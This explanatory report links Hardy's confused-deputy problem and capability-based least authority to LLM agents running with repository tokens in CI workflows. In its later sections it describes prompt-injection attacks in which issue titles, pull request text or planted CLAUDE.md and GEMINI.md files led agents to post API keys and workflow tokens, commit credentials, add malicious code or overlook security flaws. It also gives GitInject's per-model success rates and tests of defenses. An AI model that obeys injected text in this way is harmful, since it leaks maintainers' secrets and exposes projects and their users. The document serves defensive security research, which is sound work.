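# The confused deputy problem in CI automation: do LLM agents with repository tokens need capability-style least authority?

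## What is a confused deputy, and how do capabilities prevent one?

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker steers, through input alone, into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The program does the damage with rights it legitimately holds, so the attacker does not have to break into it or steal a password. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in 1988. It has since appeared on the web and, more recently, in AI agents that handle bug reports and code changes for software projects. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and authorises its holder to use it.

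### The billing file at Tymshare

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years before he wrote, so around 1977, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output.

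The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler collect statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They wrote that file's name into the compiler's code. To let it write to STAT, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory.

Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

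Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could check the file name and refuse to write into other directories, but people have good reasons to send output to another directory. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one arrived.

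The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff granted the license to support a different feature. To catch this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file, and Hardy says that even then it is not clear what to do in each one. The operating system's rules for opening files also kept growing. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions, they took fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s.

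In his diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It had the rights of the user who started it, and the license added the right to write in SYSX. Its programmers meant it to use the license when saving statistics and the user's rights when saving debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a file name, so the programmers could not specify which right to use. According to a 2014 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the compiler implicitly used the union of both sets of rights every time.

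Tymshare tried a repair along these lines, adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, select one of its two authorities before making a request. This would have prevented the billing incident, because the compiler would have selected the user's authority before asking for BILL, and the operating system would have refused. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files, and nobody could see how to generalise the call to cover them. The repair also required changes throughout the system. The MIT lecture covers a related idea, in which the compiler itself checks whether the user could have opened the file. Programmers may forget to make the check, or the operating system's rules may change later and leave the compiler's copy out of date.

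### One reference for the name and the right

In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file from the start. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, to the file where that output should go. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second. It needs no file names, and the operating system needs no separate rule about who may open what, because a capability both identifies a file and authorizes access to it. A user who has no right to write to BILL cannot get a capability to pass for it, so the attack fails before the compiler starts.

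Hardy notes that anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities must remember to protect STAT as well. If Tymshare had narrowed the license to cover only STAT, the billing records would have been safe. But a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics, because the compiler needs the right to write there and the operating system could not distinguish writing statistics from writing debugging output. Narrowing the compiler's authority limits the damage, but to remove the confusion, the compiler has to select which right each write depends on.

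People had known for years that a capability combines a name with a right. Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, credits Hardy as the first to explain why the two need to be combined.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses two ways of copying a file to show that ordinary Unix systems already contain both arrangements. In the first, the user runs the copying program `cp` and types two file names. The shell, which interprets the user's commands, passes `cp` the names as strings, and `cp` opens the files itself. To work with any names the user might type, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can. In the second, the user runs `cat`, which copies its input to its output, and tells the shell to connect the input to one file and the output to the other. The shell opens both files and passes `cat` two open file descriptors, so `cat` needs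 access only to those two files to make the same copy.

A file descriptor is unforgeable, the MIT lecture explains, because the operating system looks it up in a table it keeps for each running program. The descriptor is only a small whole number, and a program can make up any number, but an invented one refers either to a file the program already has open or to nothing.

The same approach works for the compiler. In UT Austin's teaching slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open descriptor. If a user names the billing file and the launcher has no right to it, the launcher returns an error without running the compiler.

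Unix gets only part of the benefit from this, because `cat` still runs with all of the user's rights. Descriptors also restrict access too coarsely. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010), which added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, points out that even a descriptor opened for reading lets its holder change the file's access settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists the permitted operations, out of roughly 60 possible ones. A program can derive a new capability from an old one only if the new rights are a subset of the old. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation.

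Capsicum also has a mode in which a program loses access to global names, such as file paths, and can reach only what its capabilities allow. This restriction matters as much as the capabilities do, because a compiler that receives a descriptor but can still use its license to open files by name is as easy to confuse as before. Hardy thought that some systems he had seen, which added capabilities on top of the traditional mechanisms, suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages.

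### Access lists and ambient authority

The usual alternative to a capability is an access list, which is attached to a resource and records who may use it. Unix and Windows file permissions work this way. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues against the common belief that access lists and capabilities are the same information stored in two ways. The belief comes from a standard table that has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Each column is an access list, and each row is the set of capabilities held by one user or program.

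At any given moment the table is the same either way, but it doesn't show how programs refer to resources or how rights are transferred. Under access lists, a program must identify a resource by something separate from the right to use it, normally a name, and anyone can supply a name. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name, the staff supplied the authority, and the operating system combined them. With capabilities, the reference is itself the right, so users cannot direct the compiler to a file they could not use themselves.

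Access lists also have to name the parties they admit. Administrators need those parties to be long-lived, so in practice they list user accounts, and every program run from an account gets the same rights. A capability system gives each running copy of a program its own set of capabilities, so the same program can run with less authority for one task than for another.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term "ambient authority" for what went wrong with the compiler. It means authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. A Unix program opening a file works the same way. It gives a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

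A program without ambient authority can still be a confused deputy. It might hold a separate capability for each purpose but, when a request is refused, try all of them until one works. Capabilities let a programmer keep each right tied to its purpose, and they make the safe way of writing the program the natural one, but the programmer can still make mistakes.

### Confinement and revocation

Miller, Yee and Shapiro also counted as myths two objections to capabilities that were common in the research literature. One is that nobody can confine a capability, because a program that holds one can hand it to any other program. The other is that nobody can take a capability back.

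The first objection comes from an argument W. E. Boebert published in 1984. It concerns a system with secret and public storage. A secret-level program may read public data but must never write any, since it could leak secrets that way. A public-level program holds a capability to write to public storage and saves a copy of that capability there. The secret-level program reads the copy and gains the write access that the rules deny it.

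Boebert's argument holds if programs can store and read capabilities wherever they can store and read data. Most capability systems do not allow this. Their kernels keep capabilities apart from ordinary data and control the two separately, so the secret-level program can read public data without picking up a capability. In these systems a program also needs a capability to another program before it can send it anything, so two groups of programs with no chain of references between them cannot pass rights to each other. Boebert's result does hold for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, which a program can copy like any other text, unless the designers take special precautions.

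Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that this confinement covers only communication through the system's official channels. Their analysis does not cover programs that signal to each other covertly, for instance through the timing of their actions.

The answer to the second objection is to give access through a forwarder, which David Redell described in 1974. Suppose program A wants to give program B access to a file for a limited time. A creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and gives B a capability to the forwarder instead of the file. A keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. When A uses it, B loses access to the file, and so does anyone B shared the capability with. The objection is still literally true, since B keeps its capability, but it makes no practical difference.

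### Permission, authority and least authority

Whether B ever had access to the file depends on the distinction Miller and Shapiro draw between permission and authority, two terms that security writing often conflates. Permission is what a program may do directly to the things it can reach. Authority is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. B never had permission to use the file, but it had authority over it through the forwarder until A turned the forwarding off. In their own example, a program that may read the system's password file sends copies to a program that may not. The second program can then learn everything in the file without having permission to read it.

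A list of permissions can therefore be misleading. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers, after an incident, a list of every program with permission to use the compromised resource. B would not be on that list. A program's authority depends on which other programs it can reach and how those programs behave, and their behavior is much harder to determine from a configuration. Miller's definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal versions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

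The distinction also clarifies the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should run with only the privileges its task requires. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle's 1975 wording means least permission or least authority. They argue for least authority, which means giving a program only the authority that the current request needs.

In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) argue that nobody can work out the right amount of authority before a request arrives. Their example is a Solitaire game that needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks, and save the score in a file the player chooses. An administrator can write the first two permissions into a policy in advance, but can't know which file the player will choose, and so has to allow either every file or none. Passing a capability with the request solves this because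 the player grants access to a file by choosing it. Tymshare's compiler also needed access that depended on the user's choice. The least authority it needed for output on any one run covered the statistics file and whichever file the user had picked for debugging, and no license granted in advance could have specified the second.

### Language-model agents in CI

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests and often releases software when a repository, the shared store of a project's code, changes or an event occurs in it. The file that defines this automation is a workflow. It contains jobs, which each run on one machine, and each job is made of steps. On GitHub, for example, a workflow can label every new issue, which is a bug report or request posted to the project. The platform issues each job a workflow token, a credential for acting on the repository. On GitHub, the token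 expires no later than the end of the job. In an LLM step, an agent built on a large language model reads content and calls tools. Some of that content is untrusted text, written by people without write access to the repository. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows. It works because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, which is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

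## What authority does an LLM step in a CI workflow hold?

The harm a confused agent can do depends on what its step can access while it reads a stranger's text. Suppose the maintainers of a public GitHub repository want an agent to sort new issues. They write a workflow that starts whenever someone opens an issue and has a single job with two steps. A checkout step copies the repository's files onto the machine so the agent can look up the code an issue describes. An LLM step then reads the issue, picks a label and posts a comment. The maintainers give the job permission only to read the code and write to issues.

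### One run, from the new issue to the end of the job

When a stranger opens an issue that triggers a workflow, GitHub creates a token for the job. The token lets the job act as an app that GitHub installs on the repository when maintainers enable GitHub Actions, its CI service. According to GitHub, the token works only in the repository that contains the workflow. It lasts at most six hours on a GitHub-hosted machine, because that is the longest a job can run there. When the LLM agent in the job posts a comment, GitHub checks the app's permissions, not those of the person who opened the issue.

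By default, the checkout step leaves a copy of this token on disk so that later steps can run Git commands without logging in again. The copy adds no new rights, but an agent that can read files may find the token there even if the maintainers never passed it to the LLM step. One setting stops the checkout step from saving the token. DevToCash's *Build a GitHub Actions Security Agent* (2026) lists this change among the mechanical fixes that tools can make without a model.

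The job may also have secrets, which are passwords and keys that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows. Most LLM steps need at least one, the key to the model provider's service. Some repositories also store a personal access token, which a user creates by hand. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) consider this token riskier than the workflow token because it lasts longer and can cover several repositories. GitHub's own agent, Copilot CLI, no longer needs one because it can now run on the workflow token. Steps in a job share its secrets and file system, so if the maintainers add a publishing key for another step, the agent may be able to reach that too.

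Workflows also share a cache, where they keep files such as downloaded libraries between runs. GitHub issues a separate token for the cache, which used to give read and write access for every event, so a run that a stranger had influenced could leave files in the cache for a more privileged workflow to load. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that, since June 2026, the token is read-only if outsiders can trigger the event and the run uses the cache of the default branch, the main line of the project's code. The triage job meets both conditions, so its agent can read the shared cache but can't change it unless the maintainers override the restriction.

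Some jobs can obtain credentials they do not start with. If the maintainers grant the `id-token: write` permission, the job can request an identity token from GitHub, which is a signed statement of the organization, repository and branch the job comes from. A cloud provider checks the token against conditions the customer has set and gives the job temporary credentials. Mohler (2024), in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows*, recommends this over stored secrets because it leaves no long-lived key to steal. Moazen and colleagues nevertheless rate the permission as critical. Anyone who controls the job can impersonate it to the cloud provider, even though the permission gives no write access to the repository.

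The triage job has no such permission, but other LLM steps use identity tokens. In Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, researchers attacked run-gemini-cli, Google's package for running its Gemini agent in a workflow, by putting a prompt injection in a public issue. The agent's list of permitted tools failed to restrict it, a file of identity credentials was exposed, and the researchers gained Editor access to a Google Cloud project.

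A GitHub-hosted machine can also connect to the internet by default. The workflow token's permissions don't control this, so an agent that has read a secret may be able to send it elsewhere. Some projects run jobs on their own machines instead. Mohler warns that malicious code may then reach the machine's surrounding network or leave unwanted files behind.

When the job ends, GitHub destroys the hosted machine and the workflow token expires. The label and the comment remain, and a stolen secret keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it.

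An agent's tools determine how much of this authority it can use. An agent that can run shell commands can try everything described here. One whose only tool adds a label to the current issue can do far less, provided the restriction works.

### How GitHub scopes the workflow token

GitHub divides the token's permissions into categories by type of content. Moazen and colleagues count fourteen, including contents (which covers the code), issues, pull requests, packages and deployments. For most categories, the workflow's author chooses read, write or none, and write includes read. GitHub has since made the categories finer. In January 2026, it separated information about build products from the contents category (GitHub, *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available*, 2026). Later that year, it added a read-only permission for alerts about vulnerable dependencies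 (GitHub, 2026).

The author can set permissions for the whole workflow or for one job. If the author lists any category, GitHub sets the unlisted ones to none. If the file lists no permissions, the job gets the default chosen by the repository or its organization. That default was originally read and write access to almost everything. It is now read-only for new repositories and organizations, but GitHub acknowledged after the change that a significant number of workflows still had write access they did not need. awesome-copilot's *Permissions and Tokens* (2026), part of a collection of guidance for coding agents, gives the same warning about older repositories. If the maintainers of the triage workflow forgot to list its permissions, the agent could change the project's code in an old repository but could not add a label in a new one.

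Every step in a job gets the same permissions. Moazen and colleagues illustrate this with a job adapted from the activeadmin project. One step copies the code, another lists the files a pull request changed, and a third posts comments on the pull request. Only the third needs write access to pull requests, but the second has it too, so an attacker who took over the second step could approve a pull request. The triage job has the same weakness. If the maintainers added a step that publishes releases, which requires write access to the repository's contents, the agent would get that access as well.

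The categories also can't limit a token to one issue. `issues: write` lets a workflow create and modify issues across the repository (Kaschimer, 2026, *The GitHub Actions `permissions` Block*), so an agent that needs to label issue 412 can also edit or close issue 7. Nor can the workflow's author allow labels but forbid comments, or allow changes to only one file. In each request to GitHub, the issue number identifies the resource and the token authorizes the request. Hardy's compiler had the same separation between file name and license. The author could not have put the right number in the workflow file, because the issue did not exist yet. GitHub has the number when it creates the token, since the new issue started the job, but it has no permission that would restrict the token to that issue.

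An agent can have more authority than even an accurate list of its permissions shows. For example, an agent that can read vulnerability alerts and write to public issues can combine the two permissions to publish a weakness that the project has not yet fixed. Authority can also come through other workflows. To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start new workflows for most events that a job causes with its workflow token. The two exceptions are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which exist to start workflows on request. If the token allows the agent to send either event, the agent can start a release workflow that uses secrets the agent was never given.

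### How the trigger decides what a stranger's text can reach

The event that starts a workflow, called its trigger, puts an upper limit on what the job receives. Outsiders usually propose code changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. When the `pull_request` event starts a workflow for such a change, GitHub takes the workflow file from the proposed change, so the outsider may have rewritten it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the job therefore gets a read-only token and no other secrets. GitHub applies this limit last, after the default permissions and the workflow file, so requesting write access in the file has no effect. According to GitHub's *Authentication in a workflow*, a separate setting can lift the limit, and GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* describes such control for private repositories.

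These limits are awkward for an agent that reviews code, because it usually needs a key to reach its model and write access to post its review. The `pull_request_target` event responds to the same pull requests but can provide both secrets and a token with write access. GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch, which strangers cannot change. Fiedler and Larson (2026) report in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that attackers have repeatedly got in through such workflows. In December 2024, attackers used one at Ultralytics, a computer-vision project, to tamper with the build cache, and malicious releases reached PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

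GitHub advises that a `pull_request_target` workflow may inspect a stranger's code as data but must never execute it. The rule is sensible for conventional programs, but it does not protect an LLM step. An agent reviewing a pull request only reads the code, but a comment in that code can change which tools the agent calls, so maintainers who follow the rule can still leave their write access exposed.

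The triage workflow's trigger is `issues`. A related trigger, `issue_comment`, responds to comments on both issues and pull requests. *Triggers and Privilege*, also from awesome-copilot, rates both as high risk because anyone can set them off and the job can have secrets and write access. The workflow's permissions still apply, so the triage agent can write to issues and nothing else in the repository. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that GitHub will block the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories from that date unless their policies allow it. The block doesn't cover `issues` or `issue_comment`, so it wouldn't affect the triage agent.

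An agent started by a trusted trigger can still read untrusted text. If the maintainers run the agent every night on that day's issues, no stranger can start the workflow, and GitHub's cache rules treat a schedule as trusted, so the job keeps write access to the shared cache. But the agent still reads issues that strangers wrote. Similarly, if only maintainers can call the agent by commenting, a maintainer who calls it on a stranger's issue gives it the stranger's text to read.

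On GitLab, another widely used platform, the job token (`CI_JOB_TOKEN`) carries the rights of the user who caused the job to run, limited to certain parts of GitLab's API, and expires with the job. The same LLM step can therefore have more authority when a maintainer starts it than when a junior contributor does. Each project also keeps a list of the other projects whose job tokens it accepts. The job token has traditionally been of little use for editing issues, so a triage agent usually needs a separate access token, which the maintainers store as a secret and which may be broader and last much longer. When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, GitLab normally runs the job in the fork, without access to the original project's secrets. A member of the original project can choose to run the job in that project instead, and this choice largely determines whether the job can reach those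 secrets, as the trigger does on GitHub.

### The compiler and the agent

The parts of Hardy's story correspond to parts of the triage workflow, some more closely than others.

| At Tymshare | In the workflow | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent | Closely |
| The home files license | The workflow token | Almost exactly |
| The file name the user supplied | The text of the issue | Loosely |
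| The billing file | The project's release credentials | Loosely |

The compiler's license and the agent's token are the closest match. Staff granted each in advance to make one feature work, and each covered more than that feature needed. The license covered all of SYSX, although the statistics feature wrote to a single file whose name the staff knew. The token covers every issue, although the agent needs only the new one, which nobody could have named in advance. The compiler and the agent both hold their rights legitimately, and both take input from people who lack those rights. However, the compiler also had the rights of the user who ran it. The triage agent has no credential from the stranger, so it would have no second set of rights to use under Tymshare's "switch hats" repair.

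The issue text is a much more powerful input than the file name. Tymshare's user could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, but the compiler would have written it somewhere anyway. Issue text can influence both which resource the agent acts on and what it does there, including actions unrelated to sorting issues.

The repository's other issues are a closer equivalent to the billing file than release credentials are. The billing file was in the directory that the license covered, and the triage agent's token likewise covers all issues. The agent has no reason to change the other issues while it handles a new one, but it can reach any of them by using a different issue number. An attacker would most like to get release credentials, but the token does not cover them. The agent can reach them only if they are in the same job or if it can influence another workflow that has them.

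## How can a stranger's text make the agent misuse that authority?

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published an attack on an agent similar to the triage agent above. Google used its Gemini model to sort issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, its coding agent, and the workflow inserted each new issue's title and body into the model's prompt. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the agent had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token with write access, and one of its few permitted tools could edit issues. Aikido tested the attack in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. It opened an issue with a passage posing as extra project instructions, and the agent followed them by writing the API key and the workflow token into the issue's body, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within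 four days of Aikido's report. It had already protected the workflow against an older attack, in which issue text runs as a shell command, but that protection doesn't stop a model from following instructions in the text.

*Comment and Control* (Guan, April 2026) describes similar attacks on agents from three companies. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put a pull request's title into its prompt, and the agent could run shell commands with access to the job's secrets. A malicious title made it post the maintainers' Anthropic API key and the workflow token in a comment, as if they were a security finding. Anthropic blocked the command that exposed them and added a warning to its documentation. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then used an issue's title and comments to make Google's Gemini agent post its API key, and Google paid a bounty for the finding.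 GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because it starts only when somebody assigns it an issue, and GitHub filters secrets out of its shell environment, scans its commits for credentials and restricts its network connections. Guan hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. When a user assigned the issue to Copilot, it committed four credentials to a pull request. The firewall let them through because the agent has to send its code to GitHub. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure.

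*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude in a workflow, decided who could start the agent. By default it refuses anyone without write access to the repository, but it accepted every bot account. Anyone can create a bot on GitHub and have it open an issue in a public repository, even if the repository's administrators never installed it. In Anthropic's own triage workflow, the text of such an issue could make Claude copy the job's secrets into the issue. These included the credentials for requesting an identity token, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows. Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the package and reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and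 Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing bots by default.

RyotaK also found an attack that needed no bot. Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone start the agent, and a stranger's issue could make the agent reveal its workflow token in the run's public summary. If a maintainer opened an issue that called Claude while the token was still valid, the attacker could use the token's `issues: write` permission to rewrite the issue before Claude fetched it. A second workflow, with access to much more powerful credentials, would confirm that a maintainer had made the request and then read the attacker's text. Anthropic checked who had started the agent but not who had written the text it read. A token limited to the stranger's own issue would have stopped this attack.

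Anthropic responded by turning off the public summary by default, ignoring issues edited after the workflow starts, and removing secrets from the environment of the commands Claude runs. Microsoft (2026) then found that the last of these changes didn't cover Claude's file-reading tool. In Microsoft's test, a malicious prompt made Claude read the Anthropic API key and alter it enough to get past GitHub's secret scanner. In May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem, Anthropic blocked access to the files involved. Each of these fixes closed one path to a secret but left the secret in the job. Guan had similarly objected that Anthropic's earlier fix blocked one command when others would reveal the same data. RyotaK says they have reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands.

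Attackers are already trying prompt injection on public repositories. Microsoft began its research after seeing attempts against agents from several vendors. In a fork of a large documentation project, somebody opened an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. It followed the issue's instructions, added hidden malicious code to a documentation page and prepared the change as a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test the attack before trying it elsewhere. Similar attacks threatened software releases (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*; Worty and Madder, 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*) or exposed private repositories (Levi,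 *GitLost*).

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

People publish attacks that work, so these reports are little evidence of how often agents resist. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks against several agents and recorded the attacks that failed as well as those that worked. They tested five workflows built on agents from four providers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Such workflows are common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Claude Code Action, 2,200 to the Codex equivalent and 1,600 to Gemini's.

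For each run, the researchers' software created a public repository, installed the workflow and its secrets, and opened a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then ran the workflow as it would for any project. Afterward, the software checked what had happened in the repository and deleted it. The researchers ran each attack five times against each model they tested it on.

The eleven attack scenarios had four kinds of goal. In some, the attacker tried to steal a credential, and in others, to make a reviewing agent overlook a security flaw. In one, the attacker asked an agent to list the owner's private repositories, and in another, tried to run up the owner's bill for using the model. The software could detect most successes directly, for example by finding a token in a public comment. The researchers used another language model to judge whether a review had missed a flaw,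 and checked each verdict themselves.

Simulations missed most of the attacks that succeeded in real workflows. The researchers compared GitInject with three earlier benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of these combinations succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of the fourteen, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. Several of the successful attacks relied on details of the machine that runs the job, such as the copy of the workflow token that the checkout step leaves on disk. The simulated machines had no such copy, so even an agent that obeyed the attacker could not steal the token.

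A simulation can also show attacks succeeding that GitHub would stop. In one planned scenario, an agent read the error messages of failing tests and repaired them. A pull request added a test whose error message contained instructions, and in response the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers used the repository owner's account. When they tried it from an outsider's fork, the agent never started because a condition in the workflow was not met, so they dropped the scenario.

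### Pull request text and configuration files

GitInject's attacks on pull request reviews reached the agent by two routes. In one, the attacker writes instructions in the pull request's description, which the workflow copies into the prompt. The model receives the description as part of the user's message, and its developers may have trained it to be wary of instructions there.

The other route uses a configuration file of project instructions, which coding agents look for in the repository. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`, Codex for `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI for `GEMINI.md`. Maintainers use the file to explain how to build the project or what style to follow. The agent's software loads it before the review begins and presents it to the model as instructions from the operator, the party that set the agent up. But when an agent reviews a pull request, the checkout step may copy the proposed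 version of the repository, including any configuration file the stranger has added. The software recognizes the file by its name and location and does not check who wrote it. The stranger's text then reaches the model with the maintainers' authority, although no maintainer has accepted the change.

To isolate the effect of the route, the researchers sent the same attack through the pull request's description and through `GEMINI.md`. Gemini CLI keeps its API key out of the environment it gives to shell commands, but an agent can still recover it. All three Gemini models refused to do so in all five runs when the request came in the description, but complied every time when it came in `GEMINI.md`.

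The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and two tests of Cline. The Codex workflow handles only pull requests, so the GPT models faced fewer attacks through descriptions.

| Model | Attacks through pull request or issue text | Attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
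| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven obeyed both configuration files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both kinds of attack. Newer models may not reliably resist, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both files.

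The attacks outside the table also exposed weaknesses. Cline's workflow started whenever anyone mentioned the agent in a comment, and an issue disguised as a diagnostic request made the agent, then running on GPT-4o mini, publish a list of the owner's private repositories. The attack meant to run up the owner's bill used a pull request description of the maximum length and asked for a very long answer. It worked on every workflow where the researchers tried it, including those running Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One pull request cost the owner $1.11 with Claude. Even when the model refused, the owner paid $0.32 because the model still had to read the text.

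On GitHub, each attack either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval includes success rates as high as 43.4% for an attack that always failed and as low as 56.6% for one that always succeeded. The researchers also had another model reword two of the attacks ten times each for both routes, and ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty configuration files worked and all twenty descriptions failed, so the difference between the routes did not depend on one choice of words, at least for that model. A failed attack doesn't show that a model would resist other attacks, and a patient attacker can try them. Newer models have also replaced all nine models tested, so the table is better evidence about the two routes than about the agents that projects use now.

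The choice of trigger also limits the results, which apply most directly to projects that have set up their agent to run on outsiders' pull requests. The researchers switched the Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that the agent would have its secrets when a pull request came from a fork. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Claude and Codex workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger, which by default withholds their model keys when a pull request comes from a fork.

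### GitLab and Hugging Face

Configuration-file injection needs only a checkout step that puts the attacker's file where the agent will load it, so it should work outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tested this by writing one review workflow for GitLab and another for Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and data. They tried two attacks on Claude Code, one to steal a token and one to make the agent overlook a flaw. Both attacks succeeded through `CLAUDE.md` in all five runs on both platforms, as they had on GitHub.

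Both attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab when delivered through the pull request's description. On Hugging Face, the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the manipulated review succeeded in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the user's message from the operator's instructions, which would give a description as much weight as a configuration file. They did not inspect the agent closely enough to confirm this.

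These tests cover one agent and two attacks, on workflows the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers did not test GitLab's own Duo agent or other CI platforms. The Hugging Face results also show that an agent that resists a piece of text on one platform may obey it on another.

### Other files that the agent loads

A stranger's configuration file can run code as well as give the model instructions. According to *CVE-2026-47751* in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, Claude Code Action used to load a file from the pull request's branch that listed external tools for the agent, and it enabled all of them. A stranger could use this file to run code on the job's machine and take its secrets when the action ran on the pull request. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the case where a privileged user starts the action, so checking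 who started it would not have helped. Model training would not have helped much either, because the weakness was in the software around the model.

Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74 by restoring the tool list and Claude's settings directory from the base branch before the agent starts. The base branch is the one the pull request would change, so its files come from people the project already trusts. By April 2026 the action also restored `CLAUDE.md` in the repository's top directory, but not copies in other directories, as mahangu (2026) points out in the proposed correction *fix: restoreConfigFromBase covers nested CLAUDE.md*. The route GitInject used against Claude may therefore be narrower in current versions. Isbarov and colleagues told the affected providers their findings before publishing, and they warn that any of the results may have changed since.

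Gemini CLI had a related flaw. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that a settings file in the repository could run commands on the CI machine before the agent set up its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Google fixed the flaw in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the package that runs it on GitHub.

Maintainers who want to block this route have to know every file their agent loads. The provider decides which files those are, and new versions add more. During the GitInject study, the file types expanded from Markdown to include custom commands in another format and custom tools in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could use the newer ones. Providers can't simply stop trusting project instructions, because the files are useful only if the agent follows them.

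### Which defenses worked

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defenses that maintainers can add to a workflow. They used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much each defense interferes with useful work.

| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
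|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout step does not save the token | 6 | 5 |
| Agent loses its shell commands | 5 | 4 |
| Workflow deletes Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Unsaved token, no shell commands and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
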